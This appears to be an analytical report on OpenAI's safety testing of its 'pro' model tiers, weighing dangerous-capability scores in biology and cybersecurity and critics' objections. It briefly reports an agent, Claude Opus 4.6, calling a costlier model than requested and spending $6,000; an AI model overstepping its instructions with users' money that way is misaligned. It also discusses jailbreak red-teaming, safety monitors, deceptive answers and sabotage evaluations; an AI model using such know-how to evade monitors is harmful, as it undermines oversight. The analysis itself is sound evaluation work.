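The tests went further than o3-pro in one respect, because the helpful-only o3 answered questions that the public version refuses. Those answers would probably help someone seeking help with a weapon more than a few points of accuracy would. The cybersecurity tests also allowed a generous 12 attempts. The premise holds up fairly well for cybersecurity, but in biology OpenAI published evidence only on the effect of removing refusals.

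OpenAI repeated its usual caution that the results were a lower bound. Nobody could test every possible scaffold, but OpenAI had built o3-pro itself and could have run the tests on it.

The external tests add little on this point. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers had higher query limits than ordinary customers but still had a cap. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, took the best of up to five runs when it measured whether o3 could sabotage other AI models. It managed only one run for some tests and got no results for certain o3 tests. METR tested earlier checkpoints for 15 days and advised developers to account for known elicitation gaps, meaning abilities that testers know their methods fail to bring out.

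OpenAI's description of o3 as safe rested on a finding that the model lacked High capability, so the framework did not require OpenAI to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Anything that raises capability could change that finding. For a model that OpenAI already treats as High, a few more points in biology would not change the level, and the same safeguards could cover the pro tier. The scaffolding argument is therefore weakest for a model just below the High threshold, which is where OpenAI had placed o3.

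Even so, o3-pro would probably have stayed below High. It scored 3 points higher than o3 on science questions when each model had a single attempt. The best version of o3 scored between 42% and 54% on the laboratory-procedure test, so a 3-point gain would have exceeded the expert consensus score of 54% only if o3 had already scored above 51%.

### Brundage and Mowshowitz

The critics mostly agreed with that estimate. Miles Brundage suspected that o3-pro belonged at the same Preparedness level as o3, but he objected to the lack of an explanation. He pointed out that OpenAI calls the document a system card because more than the model matters. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment, perhaps because the results would have been similar and its staff were busy with upcoming launches, he said it "should just say that". He worried more that habits of corner-cutting and groupthink would become more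 dangerous with every release as models grew more capable.

The o3-pro launch is a small example of his point about systems. One user found that o3-pro accepted about 150,000 tokens of text in ChatGPT on the first day, roughly three times as much as o3. A day later, ChatGPT rejected the same requests as too long. OpenAI had changed what the product could do, which did not require changing the model's weights.

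Mowshowitz also accepted that o3-pro might not need its own card, provided that OpenAI made its case. In *o3 Turns Pro* he listed three justifications that it could have given:

- The o3 tests had already covered higher levels of computation.
- OpenAI's Preparedness team had tested o3-pro and found no important difference.
- o3-pro was available only to $200-a-month subscribers, so it did not count as a release.

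Mowshowitz guessed that the truth was close to the second of these. On the public evidence, the claim about the o3 tests is true for cybersecurity and unsupported for biology. OpenAI has published nothing showing whether its team tested o3-pro. The subscriber argument, which Mowshowitz did not find acceptable, is factually wrong because Team subscribers and API customers had access from the first day.

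He still wanted "o3-pro on those charts," arguing that the framework relies on test results and that o3-pro's presumably differed from o3's.

That would not have cost much. The longest answer o3-pro could give through the API was 100,000 tokens, which cost $8 at the public price. One pass through the 458 questions on virology and laboratory procedures would have cost customers less than $4,000 in output, and OpenAI less than that. OpenAI already had the questions, the grading system and a helpful-only o3. Staff time before a busy summer of launches is a more plausible obstacle. A short statement saying so would have met Brundage's objection, even if not Mowshowitz's.

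OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to either of them. It later revised the o3 card, but the revised card does not mention o3-pro. In July 2025 it corrected the results of one software-engineering test, and in April 2026 it added a section on how well another model can detect bad behaviour by reading o3's chain of thought. OpenAI reports there that such monitoring generally works better when the chain is longer, so o3-pro might be easier to monitor than o3 if it reasons for longer.

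### ChatGPT agent, five weeks later

On 17 July 2025, 37 days after the release of o3-pro, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser and run code on its own computer. It was the first product OpenAI classed as High in biology, as Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* explains that the company activated the High safeguards even though it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

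*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that the agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, so the decision did not follow a leap in test scores. For the first time, OpenAI's case for releasing a product depended on its safeguards. Previously, OpenAI could argue that its models lacked the dangerous capability.

If a product with scores like o3's could be close enough to High for OpenAI to take precautions, the few points o3-pro might have added in biology were worth measuring. o3-pro was not necessarily High in June, because OpenAI was acting out of caution and the agent had abilities o3-pro lacked, such as operating its own browser.

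## GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, August 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In the system card, it explained for the first time which tests it had run on a pro tier, in this case GPT-5 Pro, which tests it had skipped, and why. But the cards for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026 do not mention those models' pro tiers, which went on sale on the same days as the main models.

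### The "strong proxies" statement

OpenAI explains the skipped tests in one sentence near the start of the card's section on behaviour, the half that covers refusals, jailbreaks, flattery, hallucinations and deception. Because GPT-5 Pro is gpt-5-thinking with parallel test-time compute, the company judged the standard model's safety results to be "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not repeat the tests.

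OpenAI went further here than in the o3-pro release note, which said only that o3-pro and o3 share an underlying model. It predicted that rerunning the tests on GPT-5 Pro would produce about the same scores. OpenAI could have checked this by running a few of the tests in both settings, but it published no such comparison.

The prediction is fairly likely to hold for jailbreaks, where gpt-5-thinking scored at least 0.995 in every category. It is less certain for deception. In the test with missing images, gpt-5-thinking answered deceptively 9% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would include at least one deceptive answer 53% of the time. A selector that ranked confident answers above admissions that the image was missing would then choose a deceptive one, while a selector that took the majority answer would almost never do so.

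### The exception for biology

OpenAI ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro, explaining that parallel compute "can further increase performance on some evaluations" and that gpt-5-thinking was near the High threshold in biology. These reasons support a sensible rule that OpenAI should test the pro setting separately whenever more compute could push a model over a threshold. Both reasons already applied to o3-pro in June 2025, so by the same reasoning OpenAI should have published biology results for it then.

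OpenAI shows GPT-5 Pro's biology scores only in charts, and its written comments on the tests do not single out the pro setting. The comments still limit how much the extra compute can have achieved, provided that they apply to every model in the charts:

| Test | OpenAI's comment on the models |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | All beat the median expert (22.1%) |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | All fell short of the median expert (42%) |
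| Tacit knowledge | All scored between the 80th-percentile expert (63%) and the expert consensus (80%), and o3 was still the best |
| TroubleshootingBench | gpt-5-thinking was the best, one point ahead of o3 |

On this reading, GPT-5 Pro did not pass any expert baseline that gpt-5-thinking had missed. It did no better than o3 on tacit knowledge, and no better than its standard version on TroubleshootingBench (unless OpenAI used "gpt-5-thinking" there for both settings). These results support using the standard model as a proxy for the Pro version in the area where OpenAI trusted that proxy least. They also make it less likely that o3-pro would have reached High, because SecureBio tested both standard models and found gpt-5-thinking about as capable as o3 in biology.

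One possible reason for the small effect is that OpenAI designed the tacit-knowledge questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field. If the network never learned a fact, further attempts will mostly produce more wrong answers.

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology with or without parallel compute, so the scores did not affect the safeguards. It also stated that its monitors covered all traffic from GPT-5 Pro, an assurance it had not given in the o3-pro release note. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the answer is safe to show.

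The monitors' reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. Nineteen biologists also spent about 380 hours attacking gpt-5-thinking through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon, and OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three. OpenAI describes no comparable exercise with the pro setting, so it is unknown whether answers that get past the monitors would be more useful if they came from GPT-5 Pro.

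### A smaller model that ran for longer

The card's cybersecurity section includes no runs with GPT-5 Pro. This was consistent with OpenAI's rule, because gpt-5-thinking was far below the High threshold in cybersecurity. In 30 tries at each of five simulated network attacks, it never succeeded without help.

The smaller and cheaper gpt-5-thinking-mini did better. Without help, it completed the easiest kind of scenario twice in 30 tries, for a pass@12 of 65%. The gap between 65% and zero is weak evidence of a real difference, since a model with a true success rate of 2 in 30 would still fail 30 times in a row about 13% of the time. The results with hints are more convincing. gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the easier scenarios, while the mini model solved one of those consistently and two others a few times. The mini model was also the first OpenAI model to complete the intrusion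 into an online shop.

OpenAI thought the likely reason was that gpt-5-thinking typically stopped sooner. If so, its score depended on how long it worked as well as on its ability, and a standard model's results are a poor proxy for any product that runs the same network for longer. Parallel attempts alone would not help much, because each would also tend to stop early. A pro tier that also lengthened each attempt might help, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-5 Pro does that.

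The mini model's success did not worry OpenAI, because the scenario it solved unaided requires little skill. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested gpt-5-thinking, found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Performance would have had to improve a great deal with extra compute to change the rating.

OpenAI could have made a stronger case for its proxies by stating how much improvement its safety conclusions could withstand, as METR did in its part of the card. METR concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through autonomous action, and that this would probably remain true after a further improvement as large as the step from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. Readers can compare a pro tier's gains with a margin like that. METR relied partly on information from OpenAI, including an assurance that the company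 knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would "drastically improve performance". OpenAI was about to sell a product that used more compute to improve performance, so the assurance holds only if that improvement was not drastic.

### Should OpenAI have tested the pro version first?

In his review of the card, Mowshowitz asked why OpenAI had not focused it on gpt-5-thinking-pro. He wanted OpenAI to use only the pro setting for every Preparedness test not run under time pressure. He thought the reason was obvious, presumably that these tests are meant to find the most a system can do.

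OpenAI already followed that logic with verbosity, running all the Preparedness tests at the highest level it had trained into the model, which was higher than API customers could choose. But outside biology, it tested with less parallel compute than it sold.

But replacing the standard model with the pro version in every test could have led OpenAI to underestimate some capabilities. o3-pro did worse than o3 at agentic coding, and the mini model did better than the larger one on the network attacks, so a more expensive setting does not reliably show the upper limit of capability. Mowshowitz's rule suits self-contained questions such as those in biology. For agentic tasks, OpenAI would need to try several settings and take the best result.

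### The GPT-5.2 card

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 in three versions: Instant, Thinking and Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) describes Pro as the "smartest and most trustworthy option for difficult questions". OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, names only Instant and Thinking.

Because the document is an update, OpenAI may have meant the proxy statement from August to carry over. It wrote that its approach to safety was largely the same as in the earlier GPT-5 cards. But that approach had included separate biology tests for the pro setting, and both reasons for them still applied. OpenAI again described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it was again selling a version with higher scores. It did not publish pro results or explain why it no longer needed them.

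The biology scores were also harder to interpret than before. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused more of the tacit-knowledge questions than earlier models and so scored below them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 83%, above the expert consensus of 80%. The model's true ability lay between its original score and 83%, so it could have been above or below the expert consensus.

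OpenAI had previously reduced this problem by testing a helpful-only version that rarely refuses. The GPT-5 card lists custom training for that purpose among its elicitation methods, while the GPT-5.2 card lists only scaffolding and prompting "where relevant". OpenAI may still have used other methods, but readers could no longer assume that it had tested a version with fewer refusals than the public product. Such testing had been one of the better reasons to think that the o3 results covered o3-pro.

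With this launch, developers could also set the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2 Pro, which complicates the idea of a single pro tier. Both Pro and Thinking offered a new top setting called xhigh, so a customer could combine the pro mechanism with the longest reasoning. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens, twelve times as much as GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI kept the same price ratio for GPT-5.4.

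### The GPT-5.4 card

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does not mention GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity, and it was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level in cybersecurity.

The model was already at High in those areas, so a few more points from a pro tier could only have brought it closer to Critical. OpenAI did not discuss in the card how far the model was from that level. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI ruled out High.

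Two outside evaluations in the card suggest how much repeated attempts could improve the model's results. Irregular, a security lab, gave the model 11 long attack scenarios. It solved 5 of them (45%), but its average success rate was 11%, so most attempts failed even on scenarios it could complete. In Apollo Research's simple simulation of technical sabotage, the model's mean score was 0.56, and the best of ten runs scored 0.74. A pro tier could close part of both gaps if its selector could recognise a successful attack.

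### An accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro

Outsiders noticed the missing pro results by accident. Parv Mahajan and a co-author were evaluating the safety of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and wanted to compare it with GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills. Claude Opus 4.6, which was running the tests for them, called GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000. The same number of tokens would have cost $500 at GPT-5.2 Thinking's price.

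*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) was posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, after the release of GPT-5.4. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art".) The post reports "quite a high uplift" from the pro version. It says that GPT-5.2 Pro without tools performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools on questions about figures in scientific papers. It gives a single score, 78.3%, and does not make clear which system it belongs to.

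They looked for an official result to compare with theirs but found no safety-relevant score for GPT-5.2 Pro. Their median guess was that, for about two months until Opus 4.6 appeared on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best system in the world on biology tasks with possible dangerous uses. The guess rests mainly on one part of LAB-Bench, which is relevant because OpenAI's own test on errors in laboratory procedures adapts questions from another part of it.

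The authors found no public information about safety tests on GPT-5.4 Pro and offered to "bet significant money" that OpenAI had not run tests as thorough as those for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Mahajan and the co-author soon had to correct the post, which had presented GPT-5.2 Pro as the only earlier case. A commenter pointed them to o3-pro and to OpenAI's argument that software around a safe model is also safe. In a note at the top, they acknowledged that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, that others had objected before them, and that pro models were "probably just fancy scaffolding". They conceded that "system" would have been a better word than "model". The title is still too strong, since OpenAI had tested the underlying model and published the results on launch day. But they were right about the narrower claim that OpenAI had published no safety results for GPT-5.4 in its pro setting.

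### Separating extra compute from a new model

To show how capable GPT-5.4 Pro was, the post compares it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (In Google's case, "Pro" is part of an ordinary model's name and does not mean extra compute.) That comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it can't show how much of the result came from the new model and how much from the pro setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* supplies the missing column:

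| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.3% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), no tools | 44.4% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 42.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.4% | 53.1% | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1% | 68.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 85.9% | 84.0% | 82.7% | 89.3% |

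GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version with a system card, did not lead on any of these benchmarks. GPT-5.4 Pro led on four of the five, though its lead in science is too small to matter. The companies gave their models different tools, so the results with tools and on BrowseComp are only roughly comparable.

Comparing OpenAI's models with each other avoids that problem. OpenAI ran nearly all of these tests at xhigh effort for both versions, so the difference comes from the pro setting. The earlier comparison was less clean because OpenAI compared o3-pro with o3 at medium effort.

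| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (its hardest mathematics problems) | 18.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 45.5% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| BrowseComp | 65.8% | 77.9% | 82.7% | 89.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| GDPval (professional tasks, wins or ties against experts) | 70.9% | 74.1% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
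| Investment-banking spreadsheets | 68.4% | 71.7% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

On the hardest mathematics problems, the pro setting raised scores more than a new model did. It added 12.5 points to GPT-5.2 and 10.9 to GPT-5.4, while moving from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking added 8.3. GPT-5.2 Pro also outscored GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released three months later. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the new model and the pro setting each added 6.6 points. OpenAI wrote a 34-page system card for the new model but nothing for the pro setting.

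The other rows are less favourable to that comparison. The new model mattered more than extra compute on ARC-AGI-2 and BrowseComp, although part of the BrowseComp gain may come from changes in OpenAI's search system between the two tests. On the professional tasks and the spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.4 Thinking. Small differences may not be reliable, since the score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 14.6% in December and four points higher in March.

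None of these is a dangerous-capability test. The post predicted that GPT-5.4 Pro would also lead on virology questions. This is plausible because the pro setting helped most with hard academic questions, but GPT-5 Pro's biology results showed no clear gain. The post also predicted that GPT-5.4 Pro would beat its rivals at agentic coding, given enough compute. OpenAI published no pro scores for coding or computer use, the benchmarks that most resemble its cybersecurity tests.

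### The concession and the proposal

Mahajan and the co-author called it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed catastrophic risks, largely because OpenAI's classifiers screen the answers of all its closed models. They objected instead to the precedent and the loss of information. If the pro version had proved much better at tasks with dangerous uses, researchers could have revised their forecasts of when serious risks would arrive.

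The concession seems right, and it weakens any claim that OpenAI endangered the public in March 2026. It also shifts the question from the model's scores to whether the classifiers covered the pro tier. OpenAI had confirmed in August 2025 that its biology monitors covered GPT-5 Pro. For GPT-5.4, it referred to those biology safeguards and described new ones for cybersecurity, but did not say whether either applied to the pro tier. Both very probably did, and OpenAI could have confirmed this in one sentence.

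The argument for publishing scores is that they help with forecasting, and it is fairly strong. A pro tier shows early what the next standard model may do at a lower price, as the mathematics results show. Knowing GPT-5.2 Pro's biology scores in December could have helped outsiders anticipate the following spring's models.

The post proposes that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation run a ready-made set of tests on every major model released without a substantial system card. The team could begin with four existing tools that cover biology, virology, general misbehaviour and attacks on blockchain software. It could also test Chinese open-weight models, whose developers often publish less. The post describes cost as the likely main obstacle, but says funders would probably be willing to pay for the computing. It also reports early interest from people in policy and technical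 circles.

Refusals may be a bigger obstacle to outside testing than money. An outside team would have to test the public version, with its safety training and monitors, and OpenAI bans users who keep asking for dangerous biological information. The team's scores would therefore reflect both what the model can do and how often it refuses, as GPT-5.2 Thinking's score on tacit knowledge did. Benchmarks such as LAB-Bench avoid much of this problem because their questions are mostly harmless. For more sensitive tests, outsiders would need special access from OpenAI, and the paper suggested that developers share their own test sets through trusted-access programmes.

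The commenter who had corrected the post suggested building a home-made pro tier from GPT-5.4 Thinking and comparing its results with those of single answers. Each answer would include a summary of its reasoning to help the judging model. The comparison would roughly quantify the "strong proxies" claim without anyone paying the pro price.

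## GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026, tested separately in some areas

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in ChatGPT on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.5 system card covers both products, although OpenAI's previous two cards had not mentioned the pro tiers. OpenAI writes that it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

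In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI made the proxy statement in the section on behaviour and treated biology as an exception. The new statement is in the introduction and applies to the whole card. It also mentions safeguards, so OpenAI could test a pro tier separately even if its capability level stays the same, for instance because its answers are harder to monitor. OpenAI doesn't explain how it decides what is material, and it gives a specific reason for only one of the tests it skipped.

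### Which tests OpenAI ran on Pro

| Test | Run on GPT-5.5 Pro? | How OpenAI counted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge | Yes | Four attempts ("reward@4") |
| Protein binding | Yes | Solved at least once in 4 |
| DNA design | Yes | Single attempt |
| Virology, laboratory procedures and tacit knowledge | Yes | Not stated |
| CVE-Bench (breaking into web applications) | Yes | Single attempt, averaged over 3 |
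| Hacking challenges, professional level | No, because GPT-5.5 had saturated the test | Solved at least once in 12 |
| Simulated network attacks | No | Solved at least once in 16 |
| VulnLMP (flaws in widely used software) | No, but GPT-5.5 had a very large compute budget | Campaigns lasting several days |
| AI self-improvement | No result mentioned | Single attempt on at least one test |
| Refusals, hallucinations and other behaviour | No, GPT-5.5 serves as the proxy | Mostly single responses |

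OpenAI's choice of which tests to run on Pro is sensible. In June, its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, put Pro's inference budget at "roughly an order of magnitude" above that of the specialised model. If Pro uses that budget for about ten attempts of ordinary length, running it separately would add little on tests that already take GPT-5.5's best result from 12 or 16 attempts, but more on tests scored from one or four. OpenAI ran Pro on most of the tests in the second group. It never gives this as its reason, so the match may be a coincidence.

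The price suggests a smaller difference. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), Pro costs $180 per million output tokens, six times as much as GPT-5.5 at $30. For GPT-5.4, the Pro version cost twelve times as much. Token prices don't directly measure computation, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

OpenAI's reason for skipping the hacking challenges is valid but incomplete. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, read GPT-5.5's score from the chart as 96%, so Pro could have gained at most four percentage points. With so little room above that score, the test couldn't show how much stronger Pro is, but a harder set of challenges might have. OpenAI introduced one with its next model series. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 14 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, which again left little room for improvement.

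CVE-Bench was a better choice for Pro because it measures consistency. OpenAI reports only that both versions did slightly better than earlier models. Mowshowitz read the improvement as a rise from 90% to 93%, but didn't say which version scored 93%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges, so a three-point rise is about one more challenge solved.

Self-improvement is the main gap in Pro's separate testing. One self-improvement test uses 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and OpenAI scored it on single attempts. Mowshowitz gives GPT-5.5's score as 1.7%. Even if Pro made ten independent attempts at that rate and always recognised a correct answer, it would reach only about 16%. High capability means performing like a good mid-career research engineer, so Pro was very unlikely to qualify on this evidence. Extra attempts could have helped more on another test, which involves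 finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments and on which GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%.

### Extra compute compared with a new model

The 23 April version of the card gives paired scores for three biology tests:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | A jump of 30% between models |
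| DNA design | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |
| Protein binding | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |

The biochemistry test includes predicting the structures of molecules and the products of chemical reactions. OpenAI says these abilities correlate with biological risk but do not contribute to it directly. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the pro setting added another 6.94 points, about five times as much. The card doesn't give the number of questions or a margin of error, so it is unclear how much of either gain could be chance.

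OpenAI doesn't define "reward@4" either. If it means the best of four answers, GPT-5.5 had already benefited from repeated attempts, and Pro still did much better. But four Pro answers might use as much computation as forty from GPT-5.5. OpenAI would have to compare the two using the same total computation to find out whether Pro can do anything that repeated use of GPT-5.5 can't.

In the DNA test, the model designs sequences meant to bind to certain proteins that control genes, and it succeeds if its design beats one from a simple, freely available program. Pro's lead of 2.7 points over GPT-5.5 corresponds to about 15 of the 550 tasks. If OpenAI ran each task once, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. In any case, it is small for ten times the computation. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13.82% chance of success, would include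 at least one winning design 77% of the time. If Pro did make about ten attempts per task, they must have been very similar, or its selector must have often failed to pick the designs that would bind well.

In the protein binding test, each task gives the model five candidate proteins, only one of which binds to the target, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model how many do. The scores match 17 successes in 492 tasks for GPT-5.4 Thinking, two for GPT-5.5 and none for Pro. A model that named one candidate at random would find the right one within four attempts in 59% of tasks (1 − 0.8⁴), which is above OpenAI's level of concern. The models probably scored so low because they named several candidates and the test required an exact answer. If GPT-5.5 nearly always makes that mistake, Pro's selector would rarely have a correct answer to choose. The difference between two successes and none is not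 evidence about the effect of extra compute.

OpenAI repeated the DNA and protein scores in the GPT-5.6 card, where it moved the levels of concern to 90% and 30% and treated the two tests as indicators of Critical capability in biology. That makes them good tests to run on Pro, since GPT-5.5 was already at High. Pro scored far below both the old and the new levels.

The fivefold ratio in biochemistry does not carry over to every test. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 scored higher than 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, the test based on scientists' own laboratory procedures. Mowshowitz read GPT-5.4's score as 36%, so the new model alone added about 12 points or more. The benchmarks in the launch post are also mixed:

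| Benchmark | Gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 | Gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (hardest mathematics) | 8.3 points | 4.2 points |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 4.1 points | 0.7 points |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 1.7 points | 5.7 points |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 1.9 points | −2.6 points |

The pro setting raised GPT-5.4's score on the hardest mathematics by 10.9 points, but raised GPT-5.5's by less than half as much. The gain in one generation is therefore a poor predictor of the gain in the next, even on the same benchmark.

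An outside measurement of an older pro tier is closer to the biochemistry result. SecureBio ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro on World Class Bio, a set of 96 open questions about biology that only a handful of experts know. Excluding questions the models refused, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% and GPT-5.2 Pro 63.2% (±3.8 points). No model in SecureBio's comparison scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. This gives some support to Mahajan and the co-author's guess that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best system in the world on potentially dangerous biology tasks, although World Class Bio mostly tests rare knowledge.

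Mowshowitz thought the selective testing of Pro was fine in most cases, but he objected that the charts left out GPT-5.4 Pro. Without its scores, readers can't tell how much the pro tier itself improved.

### The 30% jump that would trigger an investigation

OpenAI decided before running the biochemistry test that "a jump in score of 30% between models" would warrant further investigation. It could mean 30 percentage points or a relative increase of 30%:

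| Reading | Score that would trigger an investigation | GPT-5.5's gain | GPT-5.5 Pro's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 60.97% | 1.35 points | 8.29 points |
| 30% relative increase | 40.26% | 4.4% | 26.8% |

Both gains are relative to GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97%. Pro's gain was little more than a quarter of the gain required to reach the trigger on the first reading, and exactly one point short on the second.

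OpenAI almost certainly meant percentage points, because it subtracted one score from the other, wrote the result as "1.35%" and called it well within the threshold. It made that comparison only for GPT-5.5 and didn't comment on GPT-5.5 Pro's gain, which appears in the table.

A trigger of 30 points is very lenient when the starting score is 31%, because a model would have to nearly double its predecessor's score in one release. If OpenAI always compares a model with the one before, a series could also gain 20 points three times in a row and reach 91% without triggering it. The relative reading is stricter at low scores, but it can also miss gains spread over several releases.

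The measured gain also depends on the baseline. OpenAI says the test is meant to estimate the added risk over models that people can already use. These included GPT-5.4 Pro, which would probably have scored higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, so GPT-5.5 Pro's gain over its own predecessor may have been well below 26.8%. GPT-5.4 Thinking is also a reasonable baseline because few people pay for a pro tier, so comparisons with both models would be useful. The GPT-5.6 card does not list the biochemistry test, so it has no follow-up scores.

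### Tacit knowledge and the expert baseline

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% on the tacit-knowledge test, just above the expert consensus score of 80%, which is calculated by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Thinking and the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex all scored below 80%. OpenAI left Pro out of the chart and gave its score in a sentence underneath.

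The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so Pro answered 49 correctly, and the expert baseline is 48. With so few questions, the standard error of Pro's score is

√(0.817 × 0.183 / 60) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 89%. A model whose true ability was exactly 80% would score 49 or more about 45% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that Pro is better than the experts' consensus, though it probably isn't much worse.

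Refusals make the comparison with GPT-5.5 harder, as they did for GPT-5.2 Thinking's score. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when refusals earned no credit and 83.8% when OpenAI counted them as correct. GPT-5.5 scored below 80% on the first measure. It must have scored above 84.1% on the second, because OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that GPT-5.5 beat a newer model that scored 84.1%.

So the standard model had already exceeded the expert baseline on the more cautious measure, and by a wider margin than Pro's only published score, 81.67%. OpenAI does not say how many questions Pro refused. The wording suggests that Pro's score uses the first measure, which gives no credit for refusals. Pro may have had more knowledge than GPT-5.5, or it may only have refused less often. A selector that picks any substantive answer over a refusal would raise this score without adding knowledge.

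The June card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 offers some evidence that Pro did know more. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and it scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on this test. Pro scored higher than both. Because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses less than GPT-5.5, a difference in refusals is a less likely explanation for Pro's lead over GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The test has only 60 questions, so a small lead would mean little.

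None of this affected the safeguards, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology.

### VulnLMP and the Critical level in cybersecurity

OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity. It relied mainly on VulnLMP, its most open-ended cybersecurity test, to rule out the Critical level. In VulnLMP, the model tries to find and exploit unknown flaws in real, well-defended software, including web browsers, while other tests use puzzles or simulated networks.

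The model has access to the source code and can pursue many lines of investigation at once. It decides where to look, builds its own tools, reproduces any crashes and tries to turn them into working attacks. Most crashes are harmless, so OpenAI counts a crash only as a lead. Stronger evidence requires the model to produce a repeatable result, and a separate checking system must confirm that the result has a real effect on security.

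VulnLMP resembles a pro tier with a much larger budget and a better way to select answers, since it tests them against the software. Pro has to evaluate its own answers, at least when it has no outside check.

GPT-5.5 kept up campaigns for several days and found credible flaws, some of which it could partly control. It did not produce a complete working attack or any other result at the Critical level. OpenAI concluded that the main bottleneck was judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them, "not breadth of search". That supports applying the result to Pro, because parallel attempts mostly add breadth. A good selector might improve the judgement a little, since choosing among leads involves selection.

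The argument is limited because OpenAI doesn't say how much computation the campaigns used, how many it ran or how often people stepped in, although it says they were "supervised and redirected over time". A larger compute budget might have produced more, since GPT-5.5's results in the UK AI Security Institute's tests were still improving at the highest token limits allowed. But for a product with about ten times the usual budget, VulnLMP is much stronger evidence than rerunning the hacking challenges on Pro would have been.

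OpenAI did not make this argument in the card. It explained why it had no Pro result for the hacking challenges but left readers to infer that VulnLMP matters more.

### Behaviour tests that might differ for Pro

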